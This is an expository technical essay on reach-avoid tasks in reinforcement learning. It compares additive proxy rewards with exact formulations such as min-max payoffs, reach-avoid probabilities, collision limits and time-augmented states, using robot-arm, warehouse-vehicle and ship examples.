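# Why additive Markov rewards misrepresent reach-avoid tasks

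## Reach-avoid tasks and the rewards used in their place

In a reach-avoid task, an agent has to reach a goal without first entering a forbidden region. For example, a delivery robot must get to a loading bay without hitting anyone, and a robot arm must bring its gripper to a part without touching the fixtures around it. Classical methods from control theory compute the chance of success directly, but they divide the space of possible situations into a grid that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, put the usual practical limit at four or five variables, which is fewer than the six or seven joints of common robot arms.

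For larger systems, engineers often use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The method needs a numerical reward, so designers usually replace the task with a sum of a bonus at the goal, a penalty at obstacles and often a small penalty for every step. The agent then maximizes this sum instead of working on the task directly.

### Markov decision processes, policies and returns

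Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) motivate *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* with a warehouse vehicle that has to reach a loading dock while people walk about unpredictably. Reinforcement learning describes this as a Markov decision process. At each time step the vehicle is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a next state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. The state might consist of the vehicle's position and speed and the positions of the people nearby. "Markov" means that the state contains all the information from the past that affects what happens next. Sutton and Barto point out in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that this is a condition on how one describes the state, and not really on the world. If the vehicle's momentum matters, the state has to include its speed.

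A policy is a rule for choosing actions: it assigns to each state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. A Markov reward is a number that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Nothing that happened earlier in the run can change it. The return is the sum of these numbers along the run, with later ones scaled down:

$$G = \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

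Here $r_t$ is the reward on step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 1 there is no discounting. With γ = 0.99, a reward on step 100 counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and with γ = 0.97 for less than 5%. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite when a run never ends. Many texts start the exponent at 0 instead of 1, which divides every return by γ and changes no comparison between policies.

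An absorbing state is one that the agent never leaves and in which it collects no further reward. If the loading dock is absorbing, the run is effectively over once the vehicle arrives, and in practice the software stops the episode there.

The same policy can produce many different runs because chance plays a part. Its expected return is the average return over those runs, weighted by their probabilities. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Sutton and Barto go further with what they call the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing such a sum.

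### The task and the three ways a run can turn out

If g is the goal region and b is the forbidden region, the reach-avoid task is "not b until g". This is written ¬b U g in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how events unfold over time. Other papers use the same formula with different labels. For example, *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) uses (¬bomb) U goal.

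 In that paper the agent moves among cells, some of which hold bombs, and the run stops at the goal.

In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) explain that "until" requires the first condition to hold at every step before the second one first comes true. The logic also requires the second condition to come true eventually, which everyday English leaves open, so a vehicle that parks safely forever has failed. A vehicle that hits someone before arriving has also failed, even if it arrives later, which is why Guo and colleagues treat avoidance as a hard constraint.

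The formula is either true or false of a whole run, so the natural measure of a policy is its reach-avoid probability, the chance that a run under that policy reaches the goal without first entering the forbidden region.

A run can end in three ways. It succeeds if the vehicle reaches the goal first, and it ends in a collision if the vehicle enters the forbidden region first. The vehicle may also reach neither, because it stands still, wanders or runs out of time. Under the formula, a collision and a harmless timeout are equally failures, although a warehouse manager would consider the collision worse.

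All three outcomes appear in a benchmark by Weihing and Eivazi (2026), *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, in which a simulated arm has a few seconds to bring its tip to a target in a workspace that contains a ball-shaped obstacle. Their best policy for the UR5e, a six-joint industrial arm, reached the target in 86.8% of runs, hit the obstacle in 4.8% and hit the arm itself in 2.7%. In the remaining runs, roughly 6%, the arm neither reached the target nor collided with anything. The benchmark's success test is a little stricter than "not b until g", because the run continues after the arm arrives and a later collision cancels the success.

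### The proxy reward

The usual substitute for the task, the proxy reward, has three terms:

$$r(s,a,s') = R\cdot\mathbf{1}[s' \in g] \;-\; C\cdot\mathbf{1}[s' \in b] \;-\; c$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. R is the goal bonus, C the collision penalty and c the step cost, which the agent pays on every step, including the last. Together with γ, that makes four numbers for the designer to choose. If both regions are absorbing, the returns for the three outcomes are:

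| Outcome | Return |
|---|---|
| Success on step T | γ^T R − c(γ + γ² + … + γ^T) |
| Collision on step k | −γ^k C − c(γ + γ² + … + γ^k) |
| Neither, up to a time limit of H steps | −c(γ + γ² + … + γ^H) |

Arrival, safety and speed now share one scale, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Replacing several objectives with one weighted sum is called scalarization.

Practitioners have good reasons for doing this, mainly that standard algorithms need a sum of rewards. The widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm, for example, trains one network to choose actions and a second to estimate the return still to come. If exponents of γ are counted from 0, the return from any state equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the state after it. The second network can therefore learn from single steps by comparing its estimate before a step with the observed reward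 plus its discounted estimate afterwards.

Hoshino and Nakahira write success at a reach-avoid task as a maximum of products, not as a sum of per-step rewards. The product for each step has one factor for every step so far, which is 1 if the agent was outside the obstacle and 0 if it was inside, and another factor that is 1 if the agent is now at the goal and 0 otherwise. The largest product over the run is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. Standard algorithms cannot use this expression directly, but Hoshino and Nakahira find an equivalent sum by changing the state and the dynamics.

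Learning speed is another reason, and it explains why real reward functions have more terms than the formula above. Weihing and Eivazi first tried a bare reward of +1 at the target, on a version of their task without an obstacle, but the agent failed to learn. A policy that moved at random had a 0.006% chance of touching the one-centimeter target in a run of 125 steps, so it would take about two million steps to get its first nonzero reward. The agent learned the task when the reward also included dense terms, which depended on the distance to the target and gave the agent something to learn from on every step.

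The proxy is also easy to write. It depends only on whether the agent enters a goal state, an obstacle state or neither, so a designer doesn't need a map of the environment or an estimate of how risky any part of it is.

Step and collision penalties already appear in Sutton and Barto's examples, where a maze-running robot receives −1 for every step before it escapes and a can-collecting robot might receive negative rewards for bumping into things. In the same chapter, they warn that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Dense reward terms fit this advice poorly, but some are harmless. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) cites a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell that adding a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A reward for progress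 toward the goal can come close to this form, but a penalty for being near an obstacle generally does not.

Two robot-arm papers from autumn 2026 give examples of the weights used in practice. Hao used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 to train a simulated seven-joint Panda arm to reach a goal past two pillars. Jain, Grimm and Lee (2026), in *Visuomotor Robotic Pruning in Planar Orchards Using Hybrid Reinforcement Learning*, trained a UR5e to bring a pair of cutters to a chosen point on a fruit tree.

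| Term | Hao | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal bonus R | 5.0 | 3 |
| Collision penalty C | 0.2 for each step inside a pillar | 0.01 for a small branch; 0.1 for a trunk, post, wire or the arm itself |
| Step cost c | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Dense terms (weights) | distance to goal (1), progress (1), nearness to a pillar (1.5), height above the pillars (2), uneven speed (0.03) | progress to the cutting point (5), cutter at right angles to the branch (6), cutter pointing at the branch (3) |

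The ratios between the penalties are more informative than their absolute values. In the pruning reward, hitting a trunk carries the same penalty as taking one more step, which is half a second of motion. Brushing a small branch carries a tenth of that penalty, which may be reasonable because small branches bend. But in the physical trials, an operator stepped in and ended the trial whenever the arm was about to hit something hard. Hao's penalty for a step inside a pillar equals the time penalty for four steps, before counting the dense terms. A collision does not end the run in either training setup, so Hao has to distinguish four outcomes, including reaching the goal by passing through a pillar.

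In a third paper, *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), each active penalty for being near an obstacle cancels the reward for two centimeters of progress toward the goal. The paper notes that this imposes no hard safety constraint.

Critics of the practice describe it as the norm. Guo and colleagues write that most methods for learning from temporal-logic formulas give a positive reward for satisfying the formula and a negative one at the end of a failed run. Pan and colleagues write that most approaches to safe reinforcement learning also encode the goal through the reward. Both groups are proposing alternatives, so they have some interest in describing the field this way, but the arm papers support it. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) warns that when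 a task also involves a running cost such as fuel, the policy that is best for the weighted sum may not be best for the original problem.

Weihing and Eivazi added a penalty for high joint acceleration to make the arm move more smoothly. When they made the penalty too large, the agent learned to collide at once, because a collision ended the run and prevented further penalties.

### Two routes to the dock

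A small example lets us compare the proxy with the task by hand. Suppose the warehouse vehicle chooses once, at the start, between two routes to the dock. The short route passes a place where people cross. With probability p, the vehicle hits someone there on step 5 and the run ends. Otherwise, it reaches the dock on step 10. The long route avoids the crossing, takes 30 steps and carries no risk.

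The goal bonus is R = 1 and the discount factor is γ = 0.99 unless stated otherwise. The collision probability p, the collision penalty C and the step cost c remain variables because the comparison depends on their values.

Only the reach-avoid probability matters for the task, and it is 1 − p for the short route and 1 for the long one. The expected return depends on that probability and also on R, C, c, γ and the number of steps, so ranking policies by expected return may not give the same order as ranking them by reach-avoid probability.

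## What exactly a reach-avoid task asks for

"Not b until g" is true or false of a single run, but an agent has to compare whole policies, and there is more than one way to get from runs to policies. Researchers use four versions of the task:

- The agent knows the dynamics and must succeed every time.
- Chance plays a part, and the agent maximizes its reach-avoid probability.
- The reach-avoid probability must stay above a threshold, or the collision probability below a limit.
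- Among the policies that succeed, the agent picks the one with the lowest cost in time, fuel or some other resource.

The best policy can differ between these versions, so whether a reward misrepresents the task depends partly on which version the designer has in mind.

### Guaranteed success

Suppose first that chance plays no part, so the state and the action together determine the next state. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, score a run using two functions of the state. The target margin ℓ(s) is zero or negative in the goal region and positive elsewhere. The obstacle margin h(s) is positive in the forbidden region and zero or negative elsewhere. Distances to the edges of the two regions, with the right signs, will do for both. The payoff of a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is

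$$J = \min_{t \ge 0}\ \max\Big\{\ell(s_t),\ \max_{k \le t} h(s_k)\Big\}$$

The inner maximum is the worst obstacle margin up to step t. Once the agent enters the forbidden region, this maximum stays positive for the rest of the run. The expression in braces can therefore be zero or negative only if the agent is at the goal on step t and has not entered the forbidden region by then. The minimum over t takes the lowest value of this expression during the run, so J ≤ 0 means success and J > 0 means failure.

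Suppose the warehouse vehicle moves about a meter per step and clips a shelf on its way to the dock. All margins are in meters.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target margin ℓ | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Obstacle margin h | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Worst h so far | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Larger of ℓ and worst h so far | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

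The payoff is the smallest number in the last row, 0.1, which is the depth of the collision, so the run fails. Staying at the dock for another thousand steps would not lower the payoff. If the vehicle had cleared the shelf by 10 centimeters (h = −0.1 on step 2), the payoff would have been −0.1 and the run would have succeeded.

When rewards are summed, reaching the goal later can cancel the collision. Suppose the goal bonus is 1, the collision penalty is 0.2, there is no step cost or discounting, and the run continues after the collision. The first run then has a return of 0.8, while parking at the start has a return of 0. A penalty of 2 would reverse that order, but the designer would have to know to choose it. The min-max payoff has no such weight to set.

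Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, use the same payoff with the opposite sign and use its size to measure how robustly the system meets or violates the task. This measure is useful, but it goes beyond "not b until g". As So and colleagues point out, any policy with a payoff of zero or less already solves the problem, so the payoff doesn't need to be lower.

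### The reach-avoid Bellman equation

Standard algorithms can learn an ordinary return one step at a time, and Hsu and colleagues derive an equation that allows the same for the min-max payoff. It relates the value V(s) of a state, which is the lowest payoff the agent can achieve from there, to the values of the states that can follow it. Write J₀ for the payoff of the whole run, J₁ for the payoff of the run from step 1 onward, and ℓₜ and hₜ for the margins on step t. The first move is to separate step 0 from the rest:

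$$J_0 = \min\Big\{\max\{\ell_0, h_0\},\ \min_{t\ge1}\max\big\{\ell_t,\ h_0,\ \max_{1\le k\le t}h_k\big\}\Big\}$$

The first obstacle margin, h₀, appears in every term of the second part, so we can take it outside the minimum. What remains inside is J₁:

$$J_0 = \min\big\{\max\{\ell_0, h_0\},\ \max\{h_0, J_1\}\big\}$$

Now h₀ is a floor under both parts, so it is also a floor under the smaller of them:

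$$J_0 = \max\big\{h_0,\ \min\{\ell_0, J_1\}\big\}$$

Finally, the agent chooses its actions to make the payoff as small as possible. Lowering J₁ can never raise J₀, so the agent can choose the first action by looking only at the value of the next state s′:

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \min_a V(s')\big\}\Big\}$$

We can check the recursion on the clipped run by working backward. If the run stops at the dock, the payoff from step 4 is −0.5, the larger of its two margins. From step 3 it is max{−0.6, min{0.5, −0.5}} = −0.5, so the part of the run after the collision would count as a success on its own. From step 2 it is max{0.1, min{1.5, −0.5}} = 0.1, and it stays at 0.1 back to the start. An ordinary return would add the collision and the arrival together at step 2, but here the outer maximum makes the collision override the arrival.

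The equation has a practical drawback. Standard convergence proofs require each update to shrink the error in the estimated values, and this update need not do so. Hsu and colleagues fix this with a discount factor, which they treat as the probability that the run continues:

$$V_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\max\{\ell(s),h(s)\} + \gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \min_a V_\gamma(s')\big\}\Big\}$$

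They prove that the resulting error is conservative. The agent can succeed from any state whose exact discounted value is zero or less, but for small γ the equation misses some other states from which it could also succeed. Tabbara and colleagues instead discount by multiplying the margins on step t by γᵗ. This doesn't change the margins' signs, so the same states count as successful for every positive γ.

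### The reach-avoid set

The states with V(s) ≤ 0 form the reach-avoid set. From each of them, some sequence of actions takes the agent to the goal without first entering the forbidden region. It is easier to find the states from which the agent can reach the goal and, separately, the states from which it can stay safe forever, but we can't compute the reach-avoid set by keeping the states that are in both. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons why.

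An agent may be able to reach the target from a state, and also be able to stay safe from it, without being able to do both, because the two may require different actions. Suppose a vehicle's only way to the dock leads through a forbidden area. It can reach the dock by crossing that area or stay safe by parking, but it can't reach the dock safely. Its starting state is therefore in the intersection of the reach set and the safe set, but not in the reach-avoid set.

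The intersection also wrongly excludes some states, because the task does not require the agent to stay safe forever. Hsu and colleagues use the example of a point that always moves upward at constant speed and can steer only sideways. It has to reach a target box without touching three obstacles or leaving a rectangular area. The point must eventually leave through the top, so it cannot stay safe forever from any state, and the intersection is empty. But it can reach the target first from many starting positions, all of which belong to the reach-avoid set. The same logic is useful for rules with preconditions, such as their example of a car that must not enter a road intersection until it has reached a spot where any conflicting traffic could see it.

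### The highest reach-avoid probability

If people walk around unpredictably, averaging the min-max payoff over runs does not give the success rate. For example, if the vehicle clips a shelf by 0.1 meters in 10% of runs and has a payoff of −0.5 in the rest, the average is −0.44, which looks like a comfortable success.

The stochastic version keeps only the outcome and discards the margins. *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions* (2012) builds its definition on the first entry time, the moment at which the system first enters either of the two regions. Hoshino and Nakahira use the same construction with a time limit. Let τ be the first entry time into g or b, or the time limit if that comes sooner. The run scores 1 if the state at time τ is in the goal region and 0 otherwise. The average score is then the reach-avoid probability:

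$$P_\pi(\text{success}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathbf{1}[s_\tau \in g]\big]$$

The best policy maximizes this number. Of the two routes to the dock, it chooses the long one whenever the short one carries any risk, even if that risk is one in a million and the detour takes three times as long.

The min-max approach can still help if we choose the margins carefully. Pan and colleagues pick a positive number M, then set the target margin to −M throughout the goal region and the obstacle margin to M inside the forbidden region and −M outside it. They replace the value of the next state with its discounted average and prove that a policy whose resulting value V is negative has a reach-avoid probability of at least −V/M. A value of −0.8M therefore guarantees a success probability of at least 80%.

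### Thresholds and collision limits

A designer may accept any policy whose probability of success exceeds a threshold. Hoshino and Nakahira collect all the starting states from which such a policy exists, which gives a stochastic counterpart of the reach-avoid set. Xue and Ong (2026), in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, instead fix a set of starting states and require the probability of success to be at least the threshold from each of them, because sensor noise can leave the true starting state uncertain.

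A threshold on success and a limit on collisions are different requirements. A vehicle that reaches the dock safely in at least 95% of runs collides first in at most 5%, but a vehicle that collides in at most 5% of runs may never reach the dock. *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (Li and Zitnik, 2025) gives the extreme case of an agent that stays in place, with no violations and no successes.

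*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) therefore maximizes the reach-avoid probability subject to a limit on the probability of ever entering the forbidden region. This combination has a surprising consequence, which the paper shows with an example of three states: a start, a goal and a forbidden state.

At the start, the agent can wait or make an attempt. With one choice of the parameter, an attempt succeeds 9% of the time, ends in a collision 1% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The probability of a collision must not exceed 9%. Some policies use the same action probabilities every time the agent is at the start. If such a policy makes attempts with any positive probability, the agent will eventually leave the start, with a 10% chance of a collision. This is over the limit, so the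 only permissible policy of this kind waits forever and never succeeds.

The agent can do much better by randomizing once, at the start. With probability 90% it keeps making attempts until it succeeds or collides, and with probability 10% it waits forever. It then collides in 9% of runs and succeeds in 81%. Omidi and colleagues prove that, in other instances, the gap between the two kinds of policy can come as close to 100 percentage points as we like. Each attempt is still just as risky, and the agent meets the collision limit only by giving up on 10% of runs before they start.

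### The lowest cost among policies that succeed

So and colleagues add a running cost, such as fuel, to the deterministic task. The agent must arrive without entering the forbidden region on the way, and it minimizes the total cost up to its arrival. The agent also chooses the arrival time. Because cost only ranks the policies that succeed, no amount of saved fuel can make up for a collision. So and colleagues also consider rewarding arrival and capping the cost instead. If the cap is too low, no policy can meet it, and if it is too high, the agent has no reason to save fuel.

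Under uncertainty, Pan and colleagues minimize the expected cost subject to a threshold on the reach-avoid probability. Where no policy can meet the threshold, the agent maximizes the probability instead. Suppose the short route has a 3% risk of collision, the threshold is 95% and cost means time. Both routes meet the threshold, so the agent should take the short one, although maximizing the probability would favor the long one. An agent that accepts some risk to save time may therefore be doing what the designer wants, provided that the designer has chosen the level of risk.

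A stricter form requires success with probability 1. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) imposes this requirement first, then minimizes several costs in order of priority, so the second cost matters only among policies that tie on the first. Some costs are sums over the run, and others are the largest cost of any single step.

When no strategy can guarantee success, an agent that can no longer reach the goal may accumulate cost forever. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes two remedies, both of which first maximize the probability of reaching the goal and then minimize cost. One counts only the costs of successful runs, while the other also counts the cost of a failed run until the goal becomes unreachable.

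The two remedies can favor different policies. Suppose two policies both succeed in 90% of runs. The first has a cost of 10 when it succeeds and 100 when it fails, while the second has a cost of 12 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails. If we count only the costs of successful runs, the first policy has the lower expected cost, at 9 against 10.8. If we also count the costs of failed runs, the second policy has the lower expected cost, at 10.9 against 19.

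### Where the versions come apart

Suppose people cross both routes, and the vehicle would collide in 10% of runs on the short route and 2% on the long one. No policy guarantees success, so the first version doesn't identify a route, and neither does a lowest-cost version that requires certain success. The highest-probability version selects the long route, which succeeds in 98% of runs. If the designer requires 99%, no policy qualifies, and Pan and colleagues' rule also falls back on the long route. Now suppose the vehicle may park and collisions are limited to 1% of runs. Under Omidi and colleagues' definition, the best policy is to flip a coin, take the long route on heads and stay parked on tails, which succeeds in 49% of runs and collides in 1%. A warehouse manager would probably rather know that the limit is incompatible with reliable deliveries.

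The reach-avoid probability does not distinguish crashing from stalling, since both are failures under the formula and add nothing to it. Xue and Ong, for example, set the arrival time to infinity in both cases. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) defines a dead end as a state from which every policy has zero chance of reaching the goal. A collision is therefore a dead end if it ends the run, and so is a locked room in which the vehicle sits unharmed.

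As a result, a policy with 91% successes and 9% collisions ranks above one with 90% successes and 10% harmless stalls. Many designers would want the opposite order, which a collision penalty C can produce. With a goal bonus of 1 and no discounting or per-step penalty, the first policy has an expected return of 0.91 − 0.09C and the second has 0.90, so any C above about 0.11 favors the second. A limit on collisions can also separate the two policies. The usual proxy reward therefore distinguishes collisions from stalls, which the plain reach-avoid probability does not, although a per-step penalty can undo this by penalizing a long stall more than a quick crash.

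Collisions after arrival don't count in any of the four versions. Suppose the vehicle passes the shelf with 10 centimeters to spare, reaches the dock on step 4 and backs into a wall on step 5. The min-max payoff is still −0.1, because the minimum over time occurs at step 4, before the collision. Omidi and colleagues make both regions absorbing, so later collisions can't happen in the model, but they can in a warehouse where the vehicle has to drive away again. A designer who cares about the return trip has to include it in the task, for instance by requiring the vehicle to also stay out of the forbidden region after arrival.

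Li and Zitnik object to giving avoidance strict priority in every reach-avoid problem. A driver would rather avoid a construction zone, but driving through one is not a disaster, and sometimes there is no other road. In such cases it matters how long the agent spends in the region, which a yes-or-no constraint doesn't measure. Their most extreme example is from a simulation of cell reprogramming, where an agent switches genes on and off to turn one type of cell into another. In one test, the state to avoid was the cell's starting state, so every policy violated "not b until g" before its first action. The agent could still leave that state sooner, and it left in three steps instead of five when told to avoid it.

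Li and Zitnik propose scoring arrival and avoidance separately and leaving the trade-off between them open. They measure avoidance by the share of time spent in the region rather than the total, because an agent can keep the total low by rushing straight through. But an agent can also lower the share by dawdling outside the region. They accept that some applications need strict avoidance, and that ending the run at the first violation and counting it as a failure can then be more informative. Their objection is best read as a reason to check whether a region is forbidden or merely undesirable. If it is only undesirable, a penalty for each step inside it may fairly describe what the designer wants.

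## When a sum of rewards states the task exactly

If the aim is to maximize the reach-avoid probability, an additive Markov reward can represent the task exactly. It does so when the goal region and the region to avoid are both absorbing, γ = 1, and the agent receives 1 on the step that enters the goal region and 0 on every other step.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the run starts outside both regions.

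- If the agent reaches the goal first, it enters the goal once and never leaves, so the return is 1.
- If it collides first, it never leaves the forbidden region, so it never enters the goal and the return is 0.
- If it reaches neither region, the return is also 0.

The return G is therefore 1 in every successful run and 0 in every other run, and its average is the chance of success:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = 1\cdot P_\pi(\text{success}) + 0\cdot\big(1 - P_\pi(\text{success})\big) = P_\pi(\text{success})$$

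This holds for every policy π, so the reward and the task give the same ranking of all policies, not just the same best policy. The short route to the dock has an expected return of 1 − p and the long route has 1, whatever their lengths. Like the usual proxy, the reward is label-based, meaning it depends only on which states are goals and which are obstacles.

### Adding the remaining time to the state

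Many tasks have a deadline. The best action may then depend on how much time is left as well as on position, so position alone is no longer a Markov state. With 40 steps left, the warehouse vehicle can take the 30-step route, but with 12 steps left, only the short route will get it there in time.

Hoshino and Nakahira express the task exactly as a sum of rewards, starting from the maximum of products described earlier. They add a clock to the state, which starts at the time limit τ and falls by the step length Δt on each step. They also freeze the agent's position as soon as it enters either region. The reward is 1 if the agent is in the goal region when the clock has less than one step left, and 0 otherwise.

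Their Proposition 1 is that the expected undiscounted sum of these rewards equals the probability of reaching the goal within the time limit without entering the forbidden region first:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \mathbf{1}[0 \le T_k < \Delta t]\;\mathbf{1}[\tilde s_k \in g]\Big] = P_\pi(\text{success within } \tau)$$

Here $T_k$ is the time left on step k and $\tilde s_k$ is the position with freezing. Only the last step's term in the sum can be nonzero. At that step, the frozen position is in the goal region exactly when the agent got there before any collision. For the vehicle that clips a shelf on step 2 and would otherwise reach the dock on step 4, every product in the original expression is zero from step 2 onward. In the new model, the vehicle is still stuck at the shelf when time runs out, so it receives no reward.

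The proposition assumes that the two regions don't overlap, that the controls stay constant within each step, and that the policy chooses actions from the current state and the time left. It also covers only a discrete-time version of the task, so a vehicle that clips the corner of an obstacle between two steps counts as safe. Δt therefore has to be short enough that the vehicle moves only a small distance per step compared with the size of the obstacles. Hoshino and Nakahira prove a separate theorem about the limit as Δt shrinks to zero, which needs stronger assumptions, including smooth boundaries, random noise in every direction and a smoothed edge to the goal region.

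Since the outcome can't change once the agent enters either region, the software can give any reward at that point instead of waiting for time to run out. Standard algorithms then work without modification, and Hoshino and Nakahira point out that γ can be 1 because the total reward never exceeds 1.

Omidi and colleagues, building on work by Ávila and Junca, use a different exact encoding. The agent receives 1 for every step it spends in the absorbing goal region, and the objective is the long-run average reward per step. A run that reaches the goal on step 10 averages about 0.9 after 100 steps and 0.99 after 1,000, tending to 1, while a run that never reaches it stays at 0. The expected long-run average is therefore the reach-avoid probability again.

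### The conditions for exactness

The proof for the one-time bonus relies on three conditions.

The first condition is that the state shows whether a collision has occurred. An absorbing forbidden region guarantees this, because an agent that collides stays there. If the run has to continue after a collision, an extra bit in the state can record it, and the designer gives the bonus only while the bit is 0. Without one of these measures, an agent can drive through an obstacle and still collect the full bonus. The goal must also be absorbing, or the bonus must be given only once. Otherwise, an agent could leave the dock and re-enter it for a second bonus.

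The second condition is no discounting. With γ below 1, a success on step T returns γ^T instead of 1, so an early success is worth more than a late one.

The third condition is that the reward has no other terms. A step penalty, for example, subtracts an amount that depends on how long the run lasts. This condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because some extra terms cancel out. With γ = 1, the shaping term mentioned earlier is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which adds up over a run to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If every run ends and Φ is zero wherever a run can end, shaping adds the same amount to every run from a given starting state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

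### What a collision penalty changes

A collision penalty C is an extra term that doesn't cancel, but it is sometimes harmless. With γ = 1 and a goal bonus of 1, the expected return becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = P_\pi(\text{success}) - C\,P_\pi(\text{collision})$$

If every run ends in either success or collision, the collision probability is one minus the success probability, and the return is (1 + C) P(success) − C. This rises with the success probability for any penalty C of zero or more, so a penalty of 1,000 produces the same ranking of policies as no penalty.

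That changes once the agent can stall, as in the earlier comparison of collisions with harmless stalls. Omidi and colleagues simulate a ship that has to reach a port in random winds without hitting an island or the riverbanks. It can also anchor in shallow water and stay there forever. They use no penalty, but their results for three collision limits let us work out what the expected return of the best policy would be with one:

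| Collision limit | Reaches port | Anchors forever | Collides | Return, C = 1 | Return, C = 2 | Return, C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 66.9% | 0% | 33.1% | **0.34** | 0.01 | −0.65 |
| 15% | 40.1% | 44.9% | 15.0% | 0.25 | **0.10** | −0.20 |
| 5% | 8.3% | 86.7% | 5.0% | 0.03 | −0.02 | **−0.12** |

The first of these three policies has the highest return if C is below about 1.5, the second if C is between about 1.5 and 3.2, and the third if C is above about 3.2. With a penalty of 4, a policy that reaches port in one run out of twelve ranks above one that reaches it in two out of three. If the ship couldn't anchor or otherwise stay out of both regions forever, no choice of C would change the order.

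### Learning without a discount

Designers have reasons to discount even when they don't care about speed. With γ below 1, each round of exact Bellman updates multiplies the largest error in the estimated values by at most γ. This property, called contraction, guarantees that the estimates converge to the only solution from any starting guess. With γ = 1, an error can pass from one state to the next without shrinking. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) notes that solving Bellman equations step by step requires a unique solution and a discount on every update, and that allowing γ = 1 violates both requirements.

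The failure of uniqueness is the more serious problem. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, train a neural network to estimate the reach-avoid probability of a fixed policy from the undiscounted equation

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \in b\\ \mathbb{E}[V(s')] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

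The fixed values of 1 and 0 spread backward from the two regions to the states that lead into them. But suppose the vehicle is in a locked room that contains neither the dock nor any obstacle. The equation then requires only that each state's value equal the average value of the states that follow it. Any constant satisfies this, including 0.5 and 1, although the true value is 0. Fontanari and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every run eventually enters one of the two regions with probability 1.

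Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* that a wrong solution to the Bellman equation can lead to a wrong action. In their example, one action takes the agent to a rewarded state and the other to an unrewarded state, and the agent can't leave either one. The rewarded state has a value of 1. With γ = 1 outside the rewarded state, the equation for the unrewarded state is V = V, which any value satisfies. If a solution gives that state a value of 2, the agent chooses the wrong action. The researchers prove that setting the value to 0 in every closed group of states with no rewarded state leaves only the correct solution. A learner that doesn't know the dynamics must first find out which groups are closed.

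The problem gets worse when the agent chooses its own actions and can wait. If the best attempt from the start succeeds with probability 0.97, the equation for the start is V = max{V, 0.97}, which any number from 0.97 upward satisfies. Even with the correct value, waiting looks as good as starting the attempt, because the chance of success is still 0.97 after waiting one step. An agent that always breaks this tie in favor of waiting never reaches the goal.

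Starting all the estimates at 0 avoids this problem. After n rounds of exact updates, they equal the best chance of success within n steps, which rises to the correct value as n grows. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network with random initial values. Hoshino and Nakahira's clock also solves the problem, because the values at the last step are known and the values at each earlier step can be computed from those at the next. However, the clock adds a variable to the state.

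Experiments by Fontanari and colleagues suggest that learning without a discount can work when runs end. They tested their method on a simulated one-legged hopping robot that must reach a finish line without falling, and compared the network's predictions with 4,000 simulated runs from each test state. The network labeled almost none of the states from which the robot reliably succeeded as unsafe. They then removed the goal from the equation, so that the only fixed value left was 0 for a fall. The network then labeled every state unsafe, including the 23.6% of test states from which the robot reliably stayed upright. Without a goal, a value of 0 everywhere solves the equation, so nothing in the training signal corrected the mistake.

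The last difficulty is that the agent gets no positive signal before its first success, which is also why Weihing and Eivazi's bare reward of +1 failed. Hoshino and Nakahira had this problem when they trained a simulated car to enter and hold a controlled drift. When training runs started from a wide range of states, most ended without reaching the target and taught the agent little. The researchers had to start the runs close to the target and widen the range later.

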